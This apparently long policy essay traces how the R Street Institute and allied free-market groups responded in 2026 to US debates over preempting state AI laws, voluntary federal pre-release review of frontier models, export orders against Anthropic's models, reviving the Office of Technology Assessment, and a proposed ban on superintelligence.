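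He objected to the preemption, which he expected to reach much further than Trahan's list. Courts often look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state law on chatbots for children if a company could obey it only by training its model differently. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

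The Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter," and the leaders of two unions called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described as drawn from the broader draft. The FRONTIER Act keeps the audits and transparency reports. Its duties vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

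### One state standard or fifty

The draft also exposed a weakness in the coalition's main argument. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) wrote on behalf of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, that talk of a 50-state patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality." He argued that a few large states were setting a de facto national standard. California had passed a law on safety disclosures and incident reports, and New York and Illinois had built on it.

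For frontier models, the evidence supports Knapp. The three state laws define a frontier model in largely the same way and require similar documents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but they can meet all three deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. Colorado, the coalition's favorite example in 2025, had meanwhile replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination with less demanding requirements, so at least one state had corrected its own law without an order from Congress.

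The coalition answers with the objection Thierer raised in 2025, that a few states should not make rules for the whole country. The January letter repeated it, and Chilson wrote in April that the strictest state's rules could bind everyone "without any democratic mandate from the rest of the country." But in the same article he warned that companies could not comply with "fifty different legal regimes simultaneously." That warning is much weaker if companies can satisfy every state by following the strictest one.

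Huddleston of Cato reconciles the two. In a passage that Truth on the Market quotes, she wrote that state privacy laws follow different models, so a business may not be able to comply with all of them by obeying the most restrictive one. This is a good point where states have designed their laws differently, but it does not apply well to the frontier safety laws, which share a design.

The Great American AI Act would largely meet the remaining objection, the democratic one, because Congress would be making the rules, though they would be mostly California's. Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions copy California's law almost word for word. The draft is a poor choice for anyone whose real aim is fewer rules, because for a large developer it would replace three similar state laws with one federal law of the same kind, backed by a regulator with far more expertise and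 the power to write detailed rules.

### Trading preemption for online-safety laws

The White House was pursuing a different deal in the Senate. On June 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported talks on a package that would combine preemption with laws to protect children online and combat deepfakes. Blackburn, whose withdrawal had ended the 2025 compromise, was leading the talks. The preemption would last three years, according to The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.

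The deal offered R Street a chance to get some of the preemption it wanted, but Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow rejected it three days after it was first reported. R Street's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026) advises companies, the public and policymakers to do the same, mainly because of three bills that Thierer and Withrow expected the deal to include.

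Withrow and Thierer considered the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) the most damaging. It would impose a "duty of care," a legal obligation on platforms to protect minors from listed harms, including anxiety, depression and addiction-like behavior. They argued that a platform could not know in advance which posts might contribute to a harm as vague as anxiety, so it would take down anything risky. They said the Federal Trade Commission would in effect decide what speech broke the rule, violating the First Amendment rights of platforms and users. They based this on the version the Senate passed in 2024. A House committee later proposed a version without the duty of care, but Blackburn's office had specified the Senate's, so the objection applied to the deal under discussion.

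The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores verify the age of every user and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The privacy objection is that adults would have to prove their age too. Withrow and Thierer based their constitutional argument on two Supreme Court decisions. In 2004 the Court kept a federal law on online sexual material from taking effect, partly because parents could use filters instead, and in 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. They did not mention that in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That decision concerned material that minors have no right to see, while an app store check would also apply to news and homework apps. R Street may well be right about the bill, but the law is less settled than Withrow and Thierer suggest.

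The NO FAKES Act would give people a new property right over digital replicas of their voice or likeness, and would require platforms to remove unauthorized ones on request. Withrow and Thierer thought the bill defined a replica too broadly. They expected people to use the law against satire and political cartoons, and thought those whose work was removed would have little recourse. For children's safety, they preferred the parental controls that Apple, Google, Meta and others already offer.

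They also doubted that the preemption would be worth having. They predicted "Swiss cheese" preemption that would leave existing state AI laws in place and let states add many more, while Congress set new federal minimum rules. This was partly a guess, because nobody had published the terms, but later reports made the prediction look reasonable. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that factions in the White House were divided over how broad the preemption should be, and that the House and Senate were far apart on key provisions.

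The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that had also signed the January letter, agreed with R Street. It said preemption on these terms would be a "Pyrrhic victory" because it would sacrifice the freedom to speak online.

Cato also criticized the 291-page draft that Blackburn circulated in March, which contained both KOSA and the NO FAKES Act. It called the draft a poor path forward and cited Huddleston's work on the speech and privacy problems in KOSA. NetChoice had told Connecticut legislators that a bill on AI companions violated the First Amendment, in part because it would implicitly require age checks. It would be awkward for NetChoice to accept such a requirement from Congress, but its objection to the Connecticut bill is not a public rejection of the trade.

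The Abundance Institute seems the most willing to accept an imperfect package. Taylor Barkley, its director of public policy, wrote in an undated article that preemption language "may not be perfect" but would be far better than fragmentation. But he was probably discussing an earlier proposal, and tolerating loose wording is a smaller concession than accepting KOSA. Chilson's April article is stronger evidence, because he counted the framework's protections for children among its strengths and raised none of Cato's doubts about age checks.

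### After the midterms

Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI rules by November, when Democrats won both houses. The day after the vote, Thierer wrote in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that a Democratic Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law and would spend its time on investigations and subpoenas. He expected states to fill the gap with more laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, along with a new class of rules for robots, and state and local governments to attach more conditions to data center permits. He thought the burden would fall hardest on small companies that build applications, and that it put the future of open-source AI in doubt.

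Juan Londoño of Cato was more hopeful in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). He agreed that many members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation. But any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, and Londoño thought this created an opening for a modest law that addressed the main concerns without holding back innovation.

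The two forecasts could in principle both be right, since Thierer was writing about a comprehensive law and Londoño about an opportunity for a light one. But they differ on how much a veto threat can achieve. A veto threat can stop a strict bill without persuading Democrats to vote for preemption, and if Congress does nothing, the states will keep legislating. Many Democrats can accept that outcome, but R Street and its allies have spent two years trying to prevent it. Thierer's forecast looks more likely, unless enough Democrats come to share Trahan's view that frontier models need federal rules soon.

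## Federal review of frontier models and R Street's allies on the left, 2026

Anthropic's Mythos, the model that won Trahan over to federal rules, also unsettled the White House. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, during a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract, and gave access only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies, because it feared the model would be used for hacking. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that frontier models might now be better than almost anyone at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos. By May, an administration that these groups had praised for its light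 touch was considering reviewing models before release.

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went furthest, telling Fox Business that risky models might reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug," as the safety group Encode recorded. Drug approval is a standard example of precautionary regulation. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked Hassett, but the idea had alarmed the free-market groups. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for AEI, Lyons (2026) called the idea a "stunning reversal" and argued that mandatory vetting would do little for security while harming innovation and competition. Mercatus had committed in January to opposing premature licensing. Castro, who heads the technology think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), accepted that the security fears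 were legitimate but still opposed government approval.

### The order Trump dropped and the order he signed

The order that reached Trump's desk in May was much milder than Hassett's comparison had suggested. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026) describes a leaked draft under which a developer could ask the government whether its new model was a "covered frontier model," a category that the National Security Agency (NSA) would define through classified tests. If the model qualified, the developer could let the government and "trusted partners" use it for up to 90 days before its public release, so that they could find and patch the flaws it exposed. The drafters added a clause denying that the order authorized mandatory licensing.

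Trump called off the signing on May 21, about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that day, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had made similar calls. Sacks feared that voluntary review would work as licensing in practice and that a later administration could make it mandatory. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose models the government would have tested, had supported the plan.

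Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out a more practical problem. Developers had recently released six models in three months, so a 90-day review of each would put all six in the queue at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite his point in asking whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tested models by agreement with developers, had the resources for the job. Fewer models would need review if only those with advanced hacking skills qualified, but the draft left the NSA to set that threshold.

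On June 2 Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, without a ceremony. It cut the government's early access to 30 days at most, which would reduce delays for companies but give reviewers a third as much time as before to test each of the same number of models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both versions ruled out mandatory licensing. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's guide by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), agencies had 60 days to design the tests and the voluntary framework. After the government's early access ended, the developer would release the model first to trusted partners it had chosen with officials. Much of the rest of the order concerned the government's own computer defenses.

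### A step forward, with reservations

Juan Londoño of Cato called the signed order imperfect but "a step in the right direction." This was consistent with his Washington Examiner article four days earlier, *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), in which he accepted that the new models could enable even an amateur to launch a large cyberattack. He opposed licensing but supported the Commerce Department's voluntary tests as an early warning system that could check companies' claims about safety.

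His reservations were about how much discretion the order gave officials. It did not specify what would make a model "covered," and it gave the final decision to the director of the NSA. Londoño told the Associated Press that this was a "dangerous precedent" (*Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, 560 The Answer, 2026). He thought officials could "weaponize" the policy against companies they were fighting, and named Anthropic as an example. Chilson also gave qualified approval. In *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, he called the order better than the "current informal approach."

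Hedger, speaking for NetChoice, expected Trump to keep the process light and collaborative, but predicted that without a federal law or further guardrails it "will not remain voluntary" under Trump's successors. He cited earlier administrations that had pressured social media companies for partisan ends. Within two weeks, Londoño's concern about the current administration looked more urgent than Hedger's.

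### The order to Anthropic on June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos, to the general public in the second week of June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to deny Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5 to every foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night, including Americans. The company probably had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

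The department acted after another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or got around its safeguards, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented because he applied the law to people who were merely using a model. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the government did not publish the order, so outside lawyers had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

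Thierer responded the following Monday in comments to Politico, which R Street reposted as *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He said the administration's first priority now appeared to be "taking down Anthropic." He objected to a system in which "politically unfavored actors" might have to pull products off the world market late on a Friday to satisfy particular officials. He also said the proposed review of models was clearly "not voluntary at all."

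Some evidence supports his view of the motive. Anthropic was still in its dispute with the Pentagon. Kahn had also reported in May that the White House blocked the company from giving more firms access to Mythos, while OpenAI widened access to the almost equally capable GPT-5.5 without the same scrutiny. But Bessent and others had been worried about Mythos since April, and a reported jailbreak is a plausible reason to act quickly. Nobody outside the government could settle the question without seeing the order and the evidence behind it.

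The models returned, but on July 17 the Cato Institute (2026) complained that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It concluded that the June 2 order might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, although the order's text ruled one out. Cato's verdict was much harsher than Londoño's in June.

### Would voluntary review become licensing?

Supporters of mandatory review thought the June order was too weak. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted developers of dangerous models to share them with the government and operators of critical infrastructure before release. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he said the order "lacks real teeth." One argument for mandatory review is that if a model can find unknown software flaws, early access gives defenders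 time to patch them before attackers get the model. Another is that voluntary review puts cautious companies at a disadvantage because, as Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge, a lab that takes part releases its model later than one that stays out. Voluntary review also does not reach reckless companies.

This position also had support on the right. Days before the canceled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged the president to require tests and government approval for powerful models. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group that campaigns for such measures, polled Republican voters and found that 79 percent favored government testing before release and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The poll's questions may have favored these measures, but wording is unlikely to account for majorities that large.

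The free-market groups mostly accepted that the hacking risk was real, but they worried about what officials would do with the power to review models. A future president could make participation compulsory, as Sacks and Hedger feared, but a voluntary program can also become hard to refuse without any change in the law. Levi and colleagues warned their clients that companies that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to other firms' models. A small developer that depends on federal customers would then have little choice but to join.

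The June 12 episode is weaker evidence for this argument than Thierer suggested. Lutnick used export control law, which the June 2 order did not create, and the voluntary framework did not exist yet, so he could have sent the same letter if Trump had never signed the order. The episode fits at least as well with a warning in May from Rozenshtein and Frazier, who had himself written about the 2025 moratorium with Thierer. They argued that dropping the review plan would not keep the government out of AI. Officials would still get access to models through back channels, on terms they set case by case, and a serious cyberattack would push them into indiscriminate rules. They accepted that a voluntary program could become a template for a mandatory one but preferred that risk to having no settled process.

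They assumed that a formal order would produce stable rules that people could contest. That did not happen in 2026, because the White House kept the rules secret.

### The September letter

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On September 9, 28 organizations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, and the Center for Democracy and Technology head the list of signatories. R Street and Americans for Prosperity, which had organized the preemption letters earlier in the year, also signed.

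Most of the other signatories were consumer, civil liberties and progressive groups. They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which had fought the 2025 moratorium, and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose writer Knapp had dismissed talk of a 50-state patchwork. Cato, Mercatus, NetChoice, AEI and the Abundance Institute did not sign. Inclusive Abundance Action, which did sign, is a different organization from the Abundance Institute.

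The signatories asked only for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details," and they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. They did not ask Trump to make review mandatory or to abandon it, so groups that wanted licensing and groups that wanted no review at all could both sign.

R Street could also sign without changing its positions. The signatories argued that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies would disadvantage small and open-source developers and could lead to "regulatory capture," in which leading firms come to control the rules meant for them. Thierer has made the same argument against regulation for years. The progressive groups had their own reasons to object to secrecy. The Center for American Progress had concluded, much like Cato, that the administration's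 steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one.

The letter is therefore good evidence that R Street will criticize an administration it often supports, alongside groups it usually opposes. The other five groups' absence is much weaker evidence of their views, since Cato had made the same complaint about secret standards in July, in sharper terms than the letter's.

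On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it barred developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters because Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models before release.

### Expertise for Congress

On November 19 R Street published a letter urging congressional leaders to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology from 1974 to 1995. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law behind it, so Congress could restart it just by funding it again. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for $20 million while Congress separately considered a bill to modernize the office. In its last full year, the office received $48 million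 in today's money. Five House members had introduced the modernization bill on October 29, according to *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), from Rep. Don Beyer's office. One of them, Obernolte, co-authored the Great American AI Act.

The signatories argued that Congress depends on the companies and agencies it is supposed to check. Companies have thousands of researchers, federal agencies have the national laboratories, and Congress knows what they choose to tell it. The signatories thought Congress needed independent advice on questions such as whether to preempt state AI laws and whether safety tests are reliable. The secret framework is a good example of the problem, since members of Congress were trying to write rules for frontier models without knowing the rules the executive branch already had.

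Sasha Moss, a former government affairs manager at R Street, had advocated reviving the office years before, according to R Street Institute's *OTA gets $6M in startup funding under draft spending bill*. Thierer's 2025 preemption plan also included more money, if needed, for the Commerce Department's testing center. But R Street is not the only free-market group that wants better public expertise. The letter's signatories include Kevin Kosar, a senior fellow at AEI, as well as Castro of ITIF and the head of the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball once held a post. Kosar's signature does not commit AEI. Londoño of Cato had supported federal testing in May. R Street has campaigned for technical expertise in government longer and more visibly than its allies, but they differ little in principle.

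An opponent of precautionary regulation could also easily accept the office, because it would advise Congress and could not delay a product. The one awkward point is the promise that it would "see what is coming before it arrives," because the case for permissionless innovation rests on the claim that officials are bad at predicting what is coming. R Street can reply that an adviser who guesses wrong does less damage than a regulator who does, although Congress might write the adviser's mistakes into law.

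### What R Street still rejects

Less than three weeks after signing the September letter, R Street attacked the most restrictive AI bill then before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had introduced it to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control," as Sanders's office put it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban the development and use of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models.

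Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman called the bill "authoritarian" in the R Street paper *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They objected to prison sentences of up to 20 years, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a pause with no end date. They also warned of the economic cost, citing a projection that companies would spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032.

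Their charge that Sanders contradicts himself is less convincing. Over the summer he had proposed that the public take a 50 percent stake in frontier AI companies and that a public fund share out the gains from AI. Thierer and Thielman argued that restricting AI would shrink the revenue he wanted to distribute, and suggested that his real aim was government control of the technology. But a senator can consistently want to ban the systems he considers most dangerous and tax or own part of the rest, just as many governments restrict gambling and also collect money from it.

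The bill's definition of superintelligence is a better target for criticism. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, applies the term to any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could plausibly apply those words to models already on sale in 2026. The ban would also depend on what a system can do, whether or not anyone had used it to cause harm. Thierer had objected to California's SB 1047 on the same ground, even though that bill would have let developers keep building their models.
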